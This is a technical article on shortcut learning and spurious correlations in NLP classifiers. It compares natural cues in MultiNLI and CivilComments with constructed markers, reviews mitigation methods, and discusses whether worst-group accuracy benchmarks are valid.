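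This may be because the two overlap groups require different knowledge. Inferring "It stayed cold for the entire week" from "It stayed cold for the whole week" requires only a synonym, while inferring "He stays in a cold place" from "He lives in the northern part of Canada" requires geography. A gap between overlap groups can therefore persist in a model that had no opportunity to learn the shortcut, so zero is not a sensible target for the gap.

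Joshi and colleagues also tried to erase the features from the model's internal representation by repeatedly removing the directions that a simple classifier could use to detect them. Once overlap was hard to detect, accuracy on non-entailed pairs with high overlap dropped sharply. Erasing the exclamation marks from the representation had little effect on accuracy.

### Informative features and features that matter

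Counting words in the training data cannot distinguish an irrelevant feature from a necessary one. Eisenstein (2022) illustrates this in *Informativeness and Invariance*, a response to Gardner and colleagues' idea of a competency problem, in which no single word should predict the label. He uses a small grammar for restaurant reviews, where each sentence has a food, a verb that may be negated, and an adjective. Only the verb and the adjective determine the sentiment.

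Suppose 80% of the sentences about pizza are positive and 80% of those about sushi are negative. The word "pizza" then predicts a positive label, but replacing it with "sushi" never changes the correct label. This is the classic spurious correlation, and it would not hold in a city where people prefer sushi.

For the reverse case, suppose the four combinations of verb and adjective are equally common.

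| | "delicious" | "disappointing" |
|---|---|---|
| "The pizza is ..." | positive | negative |
| "The pizza isn't ..." | negative | positive |

"Isn't" and "delicious" each occur equally often with both labels, so neither word alone is informative, and both would pass any test based on counts of individual words. Yet changing "isn't" to "is" or swapping the adjective reverses the label every time.

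Such a balance is easily upset. If people negate the verb in 10% of positive sentences and 10% of negative ones, "isn't" still predicts nothing, but 90% of the sentences with "delicious" are now positive. Eisenstein wouldn't call this a bias, since it only means that people usually say things directly. In a larger grammar, more such conditions must hold for words to be uninformative, so almost every word in real text will be somewhat informative about the label.

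Eisenstein concludes that an association between a feature and the label is necessary but not sufficient for a spurious correlation in the causal sense. Someone who knows the task also has to judge whether the label would stay the same if the feature changed. Mentions of identity in CivilComments mostly meet both conditions, while negation in MultiNLI meets only the first.

In Eisenstein's grammar, "isn't" and "delicious" can both be informative, and changing either one changes the label, so neither the counts nor the interventions give a reason to treat only "isn't" as a shortcut. People are suspicious of a classifier that relies on "isn't" because the word has no sentiment of its own, but justifying that suspicion requires a further principle. Eisenstein suggests that, across many tasks, each feature should preferably inform only a few labels directly. A direct link from negation to "contradiction"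 would violate this principle, because negation can matter for almost any task.

### Edits that people write

Researchers have also collected large numbers of human-written edits as training data. They usually ask editors to change the correct label while altering the text as little as possible, in the hope that a model trained on both versions will learn which words matter. Edits that measure reliance on a shortcut should instead leave the correct label unchanged, but the label-changing edits are still a warning about what editors do.

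In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He (2021) found that crowd workers' edits to SNLI, the older inference dataset, strengthened both of its best-known shortcuts. According to a later talk by He (2022), *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP*, 52% of examples with a negation word were contradictions in the original data, compared with 66% in the edited data. Among pairs with over 90% overlap, the share of entailments rose from 66% to 77%. When asked to turn a pair into a contradiction, many workers presumably added "not", as the original writers had done.

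The edits can also hide features that matter. Suppose a premise mentions two children eating pizza, and an editor changes "eating" to "drinking" in the hypothesis to make it false. Everything else in the hypothesis, including the number of children, now occurs once with each label. Training on many such pairs would not teach a model to attend to numbers, although changing "two" to "three" would also have made the hypothesis false. The editor has accidentally created Eisenstein's second case, a feature that is uninformative in the data but matters under intervention.

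Joshi and He tested this by training RoBERTa on sets of 1,400 SNLI examples. One set was unedited, and each of the others paired original examples with versions edited in one way. The table gives accuracy on test sets that each contain one kind of edit.

| Training data | Insertions | Word replacements | Negation edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited SNLI | 74.9% | 75.2% | 69.3% |
| Insertions | 79.3% | 67.8% | 55.0% |
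| Word replacements | 68.6% | 79.7% | 66.0% |

Training on one kind of edit raised accuracy on that kind and lowered it on the others. For example, training on insertions gave 14 points lower accuracy on negation edits than training on unedited data. Training on broader edits that replaced whole phrases generalized better to other kinds of edits, and Joshi and He found that accuracy on MultiNLI rose when the training set contained more kinds of edits.

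*Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) reports that adding such edits to training data helped no more than adding the same amount of ordinary data, and sometimes made models less robust on challenge examples. It still recommends edits for testing, where experts can choose which phenomenon to change. Ravuru and Srivastava likewise used their edited pairs only to measure what the classifiers had learned, and kept them out of training partly because of Joshi and He's results.

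## Natural shortcuts compared with constructed markers

Edits to natural texts usually change more than the suspected feature. Researchers can avoid this problem by inserting a marker that has nothing to do with the task. They decide how often the marker appears with each label in the training set, train a classifier, and test it on texts without the marker, with the marker placed at random, or with its link to the labels reversed.

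### Markers from single words to whole styles

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, used the word "honestly" as a marker in Yelp reviews. They deleted the word from every review, then inserted it into 0% of the one-star reviews, 25% of the two-star reviews, and so on up to 100% of the five-star reviews. A setting $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 multiplies these percentages in the training data. The normal test set follows the training pattern at $\lambda=1$. The "anti-test" set reverses it, so every one-star review contains "honestly" and no five-star review does.

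If the five ratings were equally common, a program that gave five stars to every review with "honestly" and one star to all others would get 40% of the normal test set right and 0% of the reversed one. BERT, trained at $\lambda=1$, scored 63.4% and 36.4%, so it used the rest of the review as well as the marker.

Lowering $\lambda$ makes "honestly" rarer by the same factor in every rating, so 40% of the reviews that contain it have five stars at any setting. At $\lambda=1$, every five-star review contains the word, so its absence rules out five stars, but at $\lambda=0.8$ a fifth of five-star reviews lack it.

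Zhou and colleagues built four more markers the same way and also applied all five to GoEmotions, a dataset of texts labelled with emotions. The table gives BERT's accuracy at $\lambda=1$.

| Marker | Yelp, normal | Yelp, reversed | GoEmotions, normal | GoEmotions, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "honestly" | 63.4% | 36.4% | 91.4% | 20.3% |
| One of 15 phrases such as "frankly speaking" | 63.5% | 44.8% | 91.0% | 50.2% |
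| An added sentence naming a country or a city | 65.0% | 38.1% | 91.5% | 33.7% |
| Formal or casual language | 60.8% | 41.5% | 89.1% | 30.2% |
| The style of Shakespeare or Hemingway | 60.4% | 33.3% | 73.7% | 18.7% |

The countries and cities in the test sets never occur in the training sets, so memorising names would not have helped BERT. It must have learned a difference between the two categories. The language model Llama2-70b rewrote the texts for the last two markers.

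Zhou and colleagues also built markers from whole topics, using beer reviews where the task is to predict the palate rating. They added a comment on aroma to most of the high-rated reviews and a comment on appearance to most of the low-rated ones. BERT's accuracy was 78.8% on the normal test set and 66.4% on a test set with this pairing reversed. In another version, each palate review came with an aroma review of the same rating, and accuracy fell from 91.2% to 69.5% when the ratings no longer matched. In film reviews, an actor's name can serve as a marker, and it is less conspicuous than a stray word because reviews name actors anyway.

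Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, added two formatting markers to film-review sentences from SST-2. One put negative sentences in capitals and positive ones in lower case. The other put "Speaker 1" before positive sentences and "Speaker 2" before negative ones. Singh tested the models on fully marked sentences and on unmarked ones, but not on sentences with the marker reversed. When 99% of the training sentences had the marker, Llama 3.2 1B scored 51 points lower on unmarked sentences than on marked ones for the capitals marker, and 30 points lower for the speaker marker. For Gemma 3 1B, the differences were 39 and 15 points. The size of the effect therefore depends on the kind of marker as well as on how often it appears with the label.

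### Most markers are stronger than natural cues

An odds ratio puts markers and natural cues on the same scale. If the two labels are equally common and a two-valued marker agrees with the label at rate $\rho$, the odds ratio is

$$r = \left(\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\right)^2$$

A constructed marker that matches the label at a rate of 90% has an odds ratio of 81, and one that matches at 99% has an odds ratio of 9,801. The natural odds ratios are about 2.3 (a rate of about 60%) for identity mentions in CivilComments, 7.4 (73%) for negation in MultiNLI and 30 (85%) for negation in FEVER. In many marker experiments, the lowest rate tested is about as high as the highest of these natural rates.

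Singh's markers are stronger than they appear from the formula. The remaining 1% of training sentences have no marker, so a marker never appears with the wrong label. But in MultiNLI, thousands of entailed and neutral pairs contain a negation word, and a network can learn from them that the cue is unreliable.

The difference in strength matters because the accuracy gap between marked and unmarked sentences grows sharply as the rate rises from 95% to 99%. For capitals, Llama's gap was 14.4 points at a rate of 90%, 17.8 at 95% and 51 at 99%. Gemma's gap at the same rates was 17.4, 19.0 and 39 points. At 99%, Llama's accuracy on unmarked sentences was 49.0%, about the same as always giving one answer.

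The number of exceptions may matter as well as their share. Singh's smaller experiments used 2,000 training sentences, which leaves about 20 unmarked when 99% are marked. In a separate comparison with 10,000 sentences, about 100 of them unmarked, Llama scored 69.6% instead of 49.0%. However, Gemma gained only one point, and Singh's main results come from a single random seed.

### From toy data to CivilComments

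In *Generative vs Discriminative?*, Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary classifiers with *generative* classifiers on artificial numbers, constructed markers and a natural shortcut. Ordinary classifiers learn the probability of a label given the text. Generative classifiers learn the probability of the text given each label, then choose the label that makes the text most likely. Some earlier work, mostly on images, had suggested that generative classifiers avoid shortcuts.

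In the toy experiment, each example had one number related to the label by design, another that agreed with the label 90% of the time, and some random noise. The two networks were nearly the same size, with 17,410 and 18,440 parameters. The generative one had lower worst-group accuracy (WGA), especially when there were many noise values. Kasa and colleagues attribute this to its having to model every part of the input, including the parts that don't help predict the label.

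In the next experiment, a language model rewrote SST-2 sentences in Gen Z slang or Shakespearean English. At the strongest correlation, 90% of the positive sentences were in slang and 90% of the negative ones were in Shakespearean English. BERT's worst-group accuracy was then about 27%, and a generative GPT-2's was near zero. The gap between the two models grew steadily as the correlation increased from 50% to 90%.

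GPT-2 also had a lower WGA at 50%, where style carried no information about sentiment. That part of the difference can't come from the shortcut, so only the growth in the difference as the correlation strengthens is evidence of greater reliance on style. A natural dataset has a single fixed correlation, so it provides no such baseline.

However, the reported averages don't fit the test set that Kasa and colleagues describe. They say they assigned styles at random in testing, which should put about a quarter of the sentences in each of the four groups. With accuracy near zero in one group, average accuracy could be at most about 75%, but they report about 90% for both models. The averages may come from a test set that kept the correlation from the training data.

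On CivilComments, BERT again had the higher WGA at every model size.

| Model size | BERT, average | BERT, WGA | Generative GPT-2, average | Generative GPT-2, WGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 91.6% | 38.1% | 88.6% | 0.0% |
| Medium | 91.7% | 43.3% | 89.7% | 27.1% |
| Large | 91.9% | 42.2% | 90.0% | 36.7% |
| Pretrained | 93.0% | 44.8% | 88.3% | 32.8% |

The ranking carries over, but probably not for the same reason. Kasa and colleagues describe the small GPT-2's score of zero as a complete failure on the hardest demographic subgroup. Its other scores suggest that it labelled every comment non-toxic, in which case it wasn't using identity mentions. If 88.6% of the test comments are non-toxic, a model that does this has an accuracy of 88.6%. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is $2 \times 0.886/1.886 = 0.940$ for the non-toxic label and 0 for the toxic one. Weighting these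 by the frequency of the labels gives $0.886 \times 0.940 = 0.833$, which is the weighted F1 they report.

The pretrained generative GPT-2 doesn't give every comment the same label, but its average accuracy is slightly below that of the constant program, which does. It may simply miss toxic comments of every kind, so these results don't confirm that the generative model relies more on identities. The toy data and the styled sentences are better evidence for Kasa and colleagues' claim.

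### Whether method rankings carry over

Researchers often want to know whether a mitigation method that works on a marker will also work on natural data. In *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective*, Zhou and Zhu (2024) compared four methods on two natural datasets and two with constructed markers. The methods were ERM, JTT, AFR (which refits the last layer) and their own method, CCR. CCR separates the network's internal features, then refits the last layer to favour those that appear necessary and sufficient for the label. The table gives WGA for BERT.

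| Dataset | Shortcut | ERM | JTT | AFR | CCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | natural | 57.4% | 69.3% | 68.7% | 70.7% |
| MultiNLI | natural | 67.9% | 72.6% | 73.4% | 75.2% |
| Yelp, author style | constructed | 85.0% | 85.8% | 85.4% | 88.7% |
| Beer, added topic | constructed | 90.0% | 90.0% | 92.0% | 93.0% |

CCR has the highest score on all four datasets, and no method scores below ERM. The order of JTT and AFR varies within each regime. The gains over ERM differ more between regimes. JTT gains 11.9 points on CivilComments and 4.7 on MultiNLI, but less than one point on Yelp and nothing on the beer reviews. The Yelp scores are consistent with a group of 240 reviews, of which ERM classified 204 correctly and JTT 206.

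This is weak evidence for a common ranking because Zhou and Zhu ran each experiment once and took the ERM, JTT and AFR scores on the natural datasets from an earlier paper. They also chose some of CCR's settings separately for each dataset.

The Yelp row also shows that similarly strong correlations can produce different group gaps. This version uses only two-star and four-star reviews, and about 25% of the two-star reviews and 75% of the four-star reviews are in Shakespeare's style, which gives an odds ratio of about 9. That is slightly higher than for negation in MultiNLI, yet ERM's group gap is only 7.0 points, compared with 14.5 on MultiNLI. One reason may be that a quarter of the Yelp reviews conflict with the shortcut, so BERT sees many counterexamples. Telling a two-star review from a four-star one is also easier than inference.

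In *Models Know Their Shortcuts*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested Shortcut Guardrail on both natural shortcuts and constructed markers. The method needs neither the original training data nor a description of the shortcut. It looks for the words that most affect the biased model's output, then trains a small add-on to keep the model's internal representation similar when single words are hidden.

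The next table compares WGA on natural CivilComments with WGA on a version that has an injected shortcut. The scores for the injected version come from *Text Classification on CivilComments controlled shortcut injection*, a page on Wizwand, which collects benchmark results. The scores for the natural version come from Zhou and Zhu for the first three methods and from Li and colleagues for the last.

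| Method | Natural shortcut | Injected shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 57.4% | 21.6% |
| JTT | 69.3% | 20.8% |
| DFR | 70.1% | 24.0% |
| Shortcut Guardrail | 74.8% | 39.6% |

The methods rank in nearly the same order in both columns, but the gains of JTT and DFR almost disappear with the injected shortcut. JTT improves on ERM by 11.9 points with the natural shortcut and loses 0.8 points with the injected one. The gain with the natural shortcut probably didn't come mainly from reduced reliance on identity mentions, since balancing toxic and non-toxic comments raises WGA by about as much. Giving toxic comments more weight would do little to reduce reliance on a marker that the experimenters had tied to the label.

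Strong markers create another difficulty for JTT because the first model makes few errors for the second to learn from. With capitals at a rate of 99%, Singh's first Llama model got only 7 of 10,000 training sentences wrong. JTT then scored 67.9% on unmarked sentences, compared with 69.6% for ordinary training.

Singh also proposed a penalty that discourages the model from representing the task and the shortcut along the same internal direction. It appeared to help with capitals and with word overlap in MultiNLI, but not with speaker labels. All four large gains were exactly 10.0 points, which would be very unlikely in separate experiments on two models and two datasets. In the plots offered as a check on other seeds, the additional curves are also described as "illustrative". The gains need independent replication before they count as evidence that a method works under both regimes.

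Method rankings can also differ between studies on natural data alone, so a failure of rankings to carry over from constructed markers to natural shortcuts has to be judged against that instability. On MultiNLI with BERT, Ravuru and Srivastava measured a WGA of 62.1% for ERM, 62.5% for JTT and 37.9% for DFR. In Zhou and Zhu's table, JTT gains 4.7 points, and the DFR score they cite for MultiNLI is 74.7%. Part of the difference may come from sample size, since Ravuru and Srivastava's worst group has only 87 examples. With RoBERTa, three of their methods had the same mean score because each got an average of 67 of those examples right.

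### The case that natural shortcuts are more realistic

Zhou and colleagues criticise earlier experiments for adding letters, punctuation marks or single words to texts, which they call unrealistic and easy to detect. They also think sophisticated language models are unlikely to rely on such markers. Their own results support the first criticism better than the second. The single word "honestly" lowered Llama2-13B's macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label, by 56 points on Yelp. On GoEmotions, it lowered Llama3-8B's macro F1 by 23 points, while the subtler distinction between countries and cities lowered it by only one.

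A more serious problem is that a method can succeed because of how experimenters inserted the marker. A2R, one of the methods Zhou and colleagues tested, picks out the sentences that seem to justify the label. On Yelp, its macro F1 fell by 0.4 points when the correlation between the label and an inserted sentence about a country or city reversed, while BERT's fell by 33. Zhou and colleagues suggest that A2R could discard this marker because it sat in a sentence of its own. When the marker was an author's style, which runs through the whole review, A2R lost 36 points and BERT lost 33, so a test with place names alone would have made A2R look much more robust than it was.

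Natural cues are usually harder to separate from the rest of the text than constructed markers. A classifier can ignore a marker such as "honestly" without making more errors, but it would get many pairs wrong if it ignored negation or word overlap. An experiment with a constructed marker therefore can't test whether a method reduces overreliance on a feature while preserving its legitimate use.

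Natural datasets also contain several shortcuts at once. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) discusses the "Whac-a-Mole" effect, in which mitigating one shortcut increases reliance on another. Researchers usually measure success on data without the shortcut they targeted, and *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that this can't reveal whether the model has switched to an unknown shortcut. Marker experiments have the same problem because the original text keeps its natural cues. For example, MultiNLI with an injected token still has its negation words, so testing only the token would miss any increase in reliance on them.

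For these reasons, success on a constructed marker should not be treated as proof that a method will help in practice, and a method meant for natural text should be required to work on natural text.

### What markers can establish

The main advantage of a constructed marker is that the experimenters know it is irrelevant. In natural data, whether a feature is irrelevant is a judgement that a model's training data can't always settle. *Peel, Don't Whack* cites a result that, without additional information, two causal explanations can fit the same training data but differ on which feature will remain reliable. Experimenters have that information when they insert the marker "honestly" themselves.

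Researchers who construct a marker can also train the same network on the same texts without the marker, or with the marker assigned at random. Most other explanations for a low score, such as difficult sentences or a weak model, apply equally to this control. The comparison is cleanest for an inserted word, because researchers can delete it without changing anything else. It is less clean for rewritten texts. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that when a language model changes the style of a middling review, it may also change the review's correct rating.

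Random assignment also reduces the effect of label errors. If 3% of the labels in a test set are wrong and experimenters assign the marker without regard to whether a label is right, then about 3% of the labels will be wrong in both the aligned and the conflicting texts, and the errors will hardly affect the comparison between them. Natural groups of very different sizes don't have this protection.

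Researchers can also use a known marker to test the tools they use to find shortcuts. Zhou and colleagues tested SHAP, a method that divides a model's output among the words of the text. In BERT trained at $\lambda=1$, "honestly" contributed 1.58 on average to the score for five stars, and other words contributed almost nothing. At a lower $\lambda$, its contribution fell to 0.53. The accuracy drop shows that BERT used the word, so if SHAP had ranked it no higher than the others, the error would have been in SHAP. Nobody can check SHAP this way on natural CivilComments, because the correct contribution of a word such as "Muslim" is unknown.

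Experiments with constructed markers can show that a training method is vulnerable to an irrelevant cue, how that vulnerability depends on the cue's strength, and whether a detection tool finds a cue known to be present. Natural data is needed to measure how much a classifier trained on CivilComments reacts to actual identity mentions, or to test whether a repair helps with the mixture of cues people really produce. But a benchmark can be realistic and still be a poor measure of shortcut reliance, as JTT's gain on natural CivilComments illustrates.

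Some researchers now routinely use both natural shortcuts and constructed markers. In *Truth over Tricks*, for example, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested seven misinformation detectors on 14 existing benchmarks and distinguished shortcuts already in the data from ones that experimenters inject.

### Natural cues at a chosen strength

A compromise is to leave the texts alone and choose which ones go into the training set. Singh did this with word overlap in MultiNLI. After merging neutral and contradiction into one label, Singh split the pairs at the median overlap and called a pair aligned if it was entailed with high overlap or not entailed with low overlap, and conflicting otherwise. Singh then sampled aligned and conflicting pairs in different proportions to get the desired correlation between word overlap and label.

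With 99% aligned pairs, Llama scored 95.8% on an aligned test set and 81.1% on a balanced one. This 14.7-point gap isn't directly comparable to the 51-point gap for capitals, because half of the balanced test set is still aligned. If Llama also scored 95.8% on that half, it scored about 66% on the conflicting half, a gap of about 29 points. That is still smaller than the gap for capitals, perhaps because overlap is harder to detect in a text, or because the MultiNLI training set was five times as large.

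The control should be a training set in which 50% of the pairs are aligned, because overlap is then uninformative. When none of the training pairs were aligned, Llama scored 17.1 points lower on the aligned test set than on the balanced one. Singh attributes this to the balanced set being easier. A simpler explanation is that a training set with no aligned pairs contains only conflicting ones, so it teaches the opposite shortcut at full strength.

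The same design would suit CivilComments, where the rarity of toxic comments makes WGA hard to interpret. The *WILDS* training set has enough comments to build training sets of 17,500 toxic and 17,500 non-toxic comments in which identity mentions agree with the label at any rate from 50% to 100%. The size and label balance of these sets would be the same at every rate. If accuracy on non-toxic comments that mention an identity fell as the rate rose, label rarity couldn't be the reason. Accuracy at 50% would estimate how hard these comments are when identity mentions carry no information about the label.

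Resampling can't isolate the effect of naming a religion or a race. Comments that do so also tend to discuss different topics from other comments, so selecting more of them changes the mix of topics too. Researchers would still have to edit the comments to find out whether a classifier reacts to the word "Muslim" or to arguments about immigration.

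## Whether the benchmarks agree with one another

If worst-group accuracy (WGA) measured a general tendency to avoid shortcuts, a training method that scored well on CivilComments would usually score well on MultiNLI too. Checking this requires scores for many methods tuned and trained in the same way. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) produced such scores with SubpopBench, which covers 20 training methods and twelve datasets of images, text and medical records. For each method and dataset, they tried 16 random combinations of settings, kept the best one and trained it again with three random seeds. They did this with group labels for both the training and validation data, for the validation data only, and for neither, training more than 10,000 models in total.

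Yang and colleagues use a version of CivilComments with 148,304 training examples, while *WILDS* has 269,038. The counts suggest that their version repeats each comment once for every identity it mentions and leaves out comments that mention none. The toxic counts for the eight identities in the *WILDS* training data add up to 26,031, which would be 17.6% of 148,304, and the class shares that Yang and colleagues report imply almost the same figure. If that is how the data was built, every example mentions an identity, so a model trained on it can learn only that some identities go with toxicity more often than others, not that mentioning any identity is a sign of toxicity.

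### What group labels and tuning are worth

The table gives worst-group accuracy (WGA) for BERT. LISA trains on blends of two examples, chosen so that the attribute no longer predicts the label. Resampling draws every group equally often, while reweighting gives more weight to the loss on small groups. When group labels are unavailable, methods that need groups treat each class as a group.

| Method | CivilComments, no group labels | CivilComments, group labels | MultiNLI, no group labels | MultiNLI, group labels |
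|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 63.2% | 63.7% | 66.4% | 66.8% |
| JTT | 51.0% | 64.3% | 65.1% | 69.1% |
| Group DRO | 61.5% | 70.6% | 64.1% | 76.0% |
| LISA | 65.8% | 73.7% | 66.8% | 73.3% |
| Resampling | 61.0% | 73.3% | 66.8% | 72.3% |
| Reweighting | 59.3% | 72.5% | 64.2% | 68.8% |

The scores in the columns with group labels are slightly inflated, because Yang and colleagues picked those models by their WGA on the test set. ERM gains at most half a point from this, so most of the larger differences probably come from the labels themselves. On MultiNLI, no method without group labels beats ERM by more than 0.4 points. The classes are already balanced there, so a method with only class labels has little to correct.

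On CivilComments, simple balancing does about as well as the specialised methods. Resampling's worst-group accuracy (WGA) is within half a point of LISA's and 2.7 points above Group DRO's. On MultiNLI, its WGA is 3.7 points below Group DRO's, and its average accuracy is 77.2%, compared with 81.1% for Group DRO. Resampling still beats ERM by 5.5 points of WGA there, whereas Sagawa and colleagues and Izmailov and colleagues both found that balancing the six groups lowered WGA. The extensive search for settings may explain the difference.

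These results also qualify the finding from *WILDS* that balancing toxic and non-toxic comments helps as much as Group DRO. In SubpopBench, complete class balance lowers WGA slightly. A milder version, which weights each class by the inverse square root of its size, reaches 68.6%, about halfway between ERM's 63.2% and LISA's 73.7%. Knowing the identities therefore seems to help on this version of the data, perhaps because complete class balance makes the model flag too many harmless comments about the identities that attract the most abuse.

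A model's WGA can rise without the model getting better at telling toxic comments from harmless ones. Resampling with group labels raises WGA by 9.6 points over ERM, but AUC, which measures how well the model ranks comments by toxicity, falls from 90.0% to 89.3%. The share of flagged comments that are toxic falls from 57.8% to 50.2%. Most of the gain apparently comes from flagging more comments. On other datasets, Yang and colleagues found the same trade-off between WGA and the lowest precision of any class, and they advise against using WGA as the only measure.

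The rule for choosing a model can matter as much as the training method. Yang and colleagues compared ways of deciding, without group labels, when to stop training, and measured how much worst-group accuracy each one lost relative to the best stopping point.

| Stop training at the highest | Loss on CivilComments | Loss on MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the worst class | 3.2 points | 1.9 points |
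| Mean of the class accuracies | 3.5 points | 3.7 points |
| Overall accuracy | 13.7 points | 3.7 points |

Overall accuracy on CivilComments favours models that miss toxic comments, and the loss of 13.7 points there is larger than LISA's advantage over ERM. A researcher who chose a new method's settings by WGA and ERM's by overall accuracy could therefore report a large improvement even if the new method had no effect.

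### Whether these datasets measure spurious correlations at all

Yang and colleagues sorted their datasets by the kind of imbalance they contain, and put neither text dataset under spurious correlations. They list MultiNLI under attribute imbalance, meaning that some attribute values are rare, and CivilComments under both attribute and class imbalance. To measure the strength of a spurious correlation, they used the normalised mutual information between the attribute $A$ and the label $Y$:

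$$\frac{2\,I(A;Y)}{H(A)+H(Y)}$$

Here $H$ is entropy, the average uncertainty about a variable, and $I$ is how much, on average, knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. The result is 0.67 for Waterbirds, 0.04 for MultiNLI and 0.02 for CivilComments.

The value for MultiNLI is low mostly because negation words are rare. When a pair contains one, the word provides about 0.56 bits of information about the label relative to the overall label distribution, more than a third of the 1.58 bits needed to determine the label. But only 7% of pairs contain such a word, so the average over all pairs is 0.04 bits.

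Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, object to mutual information for a different reason. It depends only on the data, but a correlation can't mislead a model that can't detect the attribute. In their study of why benchmarks disagree, they replaced mutual information with a measure that depends on the model.

The disagreement can be severe. In the SubpopBench results, DFR is the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++, a dataset of everyday objects, plants and animals photographed in different settings. Averaging over benchmarks would hide this, and some of them may not be measuring what they should. Bell and colleagues therefore set three requirements for a valid benchmark:

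- *ERM failure*: a model trained with ERM must do much worse on some groups than on others. They measure this by the standard deviation of its group accuracies.
- *Discriminative power*: different methods must get different scores. The measure is the standard deviation of WGA across methods.
- *Convergent validity*: a benchmark must agree with similar benchmarks more than with dissimilar ones.

Testing convergent validity requires a definition of "similar". Bell and colleagues compare benchmarks by how much harder the spurious correlation makes the task, and estimate this with a *Bayes factor*, a ratio of how well two models explain the same data:

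$$K = \log\frac{P(Y^{\mathrm{WG}}_{\mathrm{test}}\mid X^{\mathrm{WG}}_{\mathrm{test}},\,M_{RW})}{P(Y^{\mathrm{WG}}_{\mathrm{test}}\mid X^{\mathrm{WG}}_{\mathrm{test}},\,M_{ERM})}$$

$X^{\mathrm{WG}}_{\mathrm{test}}$ and $Y^{\mathrm{WG}}_{\mathrm{test}}$ are the texts or images in the worst test group and their correct labels. $M_{ERM}$ is a model trained with ERM, and $M_{RW}$ is the same kind of model trained with each example weighted by the inverse of its group's size, which penalises use of the shortcut. The size of the published values suggests that $K$ uses natural logarithms and is averaged over examples. If so, a $K$ of 1 means that the reweighted model typically gives the correct label 2.7 times as much probability as the ERM model does, for instance 68% instead of 25%.

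$K$ behaved as intended when Bell and colleagues altered the images in Waterbirds. It rose when they strengthened the correlation between birds and backgrounds or added noise to the birds. It fell when they added noise to the backgrounds, which made the shortcut harder to use. A copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds had the same $K$ as the original.

For each benchmark, they then computed its agreement with every other one, measured as the Pearson correlation ($r$) between the WGA scores of 22 methods on the two benchmarks. They plotted this agreement against the difference in $K$ and fitted a straight line. Convergent validity is the negative of the line's slope, so it is positive if agreement falls as benchmarks become less similar.

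| Benchmark | $K$ | ERM failure | Discriminative power | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.40 | 8.06 | 0.30 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| CelebA (hair colour in photographs) | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |

Bell and colleagues conclude that CivilComments is a valid benchmark but MultiNLI isn't, because MultiNLI fails the third requirement. They criticize the use of MultiNLI for a purpose its creators never intended, not the dataset itself.

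### What a negative K implies

On MultiNLI, $K$ is −0.15, meaning that the reweighted model typically gives the correct label in the worst group about 14% less probability than the ERM model does. Bell and colleagues interpret a low $K$ as a sign that the spurious correlation isn't a dominant source of difficulty. But reweighting may be a bad way to remove the effect of this correlation, since a network can memorise the few pairs in the smallest group. Group DRO raises WGA by nine points on the same dataset, which would be hard to explain if the groups made no difference.

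$K$ can also be negative when reweighting improves accuracy. Suppose an ERM model gets six of ten examples right, giving the correct label a probability of 80% on those and 30% on the others. A reweighted model gets seven right, giving the correct label a probability of 95% on those and 8% on the other three. Accuracy rises from 60% to 70%, yet $K$ is about −0.18, because the logarithm falls steeply as the probability of the correct label approaches zero. Something similar may have happened on MultiNLI, where reweighting with group labels gained two points of WGA over ERM in SubpopBench.

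Bell and colleagues checked whether $K$ depends on which reweighted model is used. They recomputed it with Group DRO as the reference, and the two versions had a correlation of 0.97 over all their benchmarks and altered datasets. This shows that the overall ordering is stable, but it is weak evidence on whether one particular value should be −0.15 or slightly above zero, especially since most of the datasets in the comparison contain images.

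On CivilComments, weights based on group size also balance the labels, and this alone could account for the published $K$ of 1.00. A classifier that ignores the text and learns only that 17.5% of the training examples are toxic would give every comment that probability. If it were trained on the reweighted data, it would give every comment 50%. On a toxic group, $K$ for these two classifiers would be ln(0.5/0.175), or about 1.05. On MultiNLI, where the labels are equally common, it would be about zero. The models behind the published $K$ presumably did learn something from the text, although the stated learning rate of 0.001 is a hundred times SubpopBench's default for BERT and could well have prevented it. Even if they did, a $K$ of 1.00 on CivilComments isn't good evidence of a strong identity shortcut, since the rarity of toxic comments could produce it.

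$K$ also requires correct attribute labels. When Bell and colleagues randomly flipped some of the Waterbirds labels, $K$ became less able to detect the correlation. The four-word negation list for MultiNLI may have a similar effect, because a pair whose hypothesis contains "didn't" is weighted as if it had no negation.

### Comparing text with images

The evidence on convergent validity is even weaker for the two text datasets. Bell and colleagues used BERT for text and ResNet-50, an image network, for everything else, and they warn in a footnote that $K$ values from the two can't be compared. For that reason, they left CivilComments out when they tested whether the benchmark with the closest $K$ is a good guide to choosing a method. Yet the slopes for MultiNLI and CivilComments depend on such comparisons, because nearly all the other benchmarks are image datasets. Given their warning, the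 two text datasets can be compared only with each other, and a single pair can't determine a slope.

A slope near zero doesn't imply disagreement either, because a benchmark would have a slope of zero whether it agreed equally well with all the others or with none of them.

A few very poor methods can also largely determine Pearson's $r$. In SubpopBench, the WGA scores of 19 methods on CivilComments with group labels have a standard deviation of 9.3 points, which falls to 4.0 without the three worst methods. Agreement between two benchmarks may then depend mostly on whether the same few methods fail on both, which is of little use to someone choosing among the good ones. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that outliers affect their measure of discriminative power.

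The rankings of the good methods are unstable even on one dataset. In Yang and colleagues' results, Group DRO came ninth on CivilComments with 70.6%. Bell and colleagues used the same software but selected models on the validation set, and Group DRO came first with 72.53%, just ahead of resampling with 72.50%.

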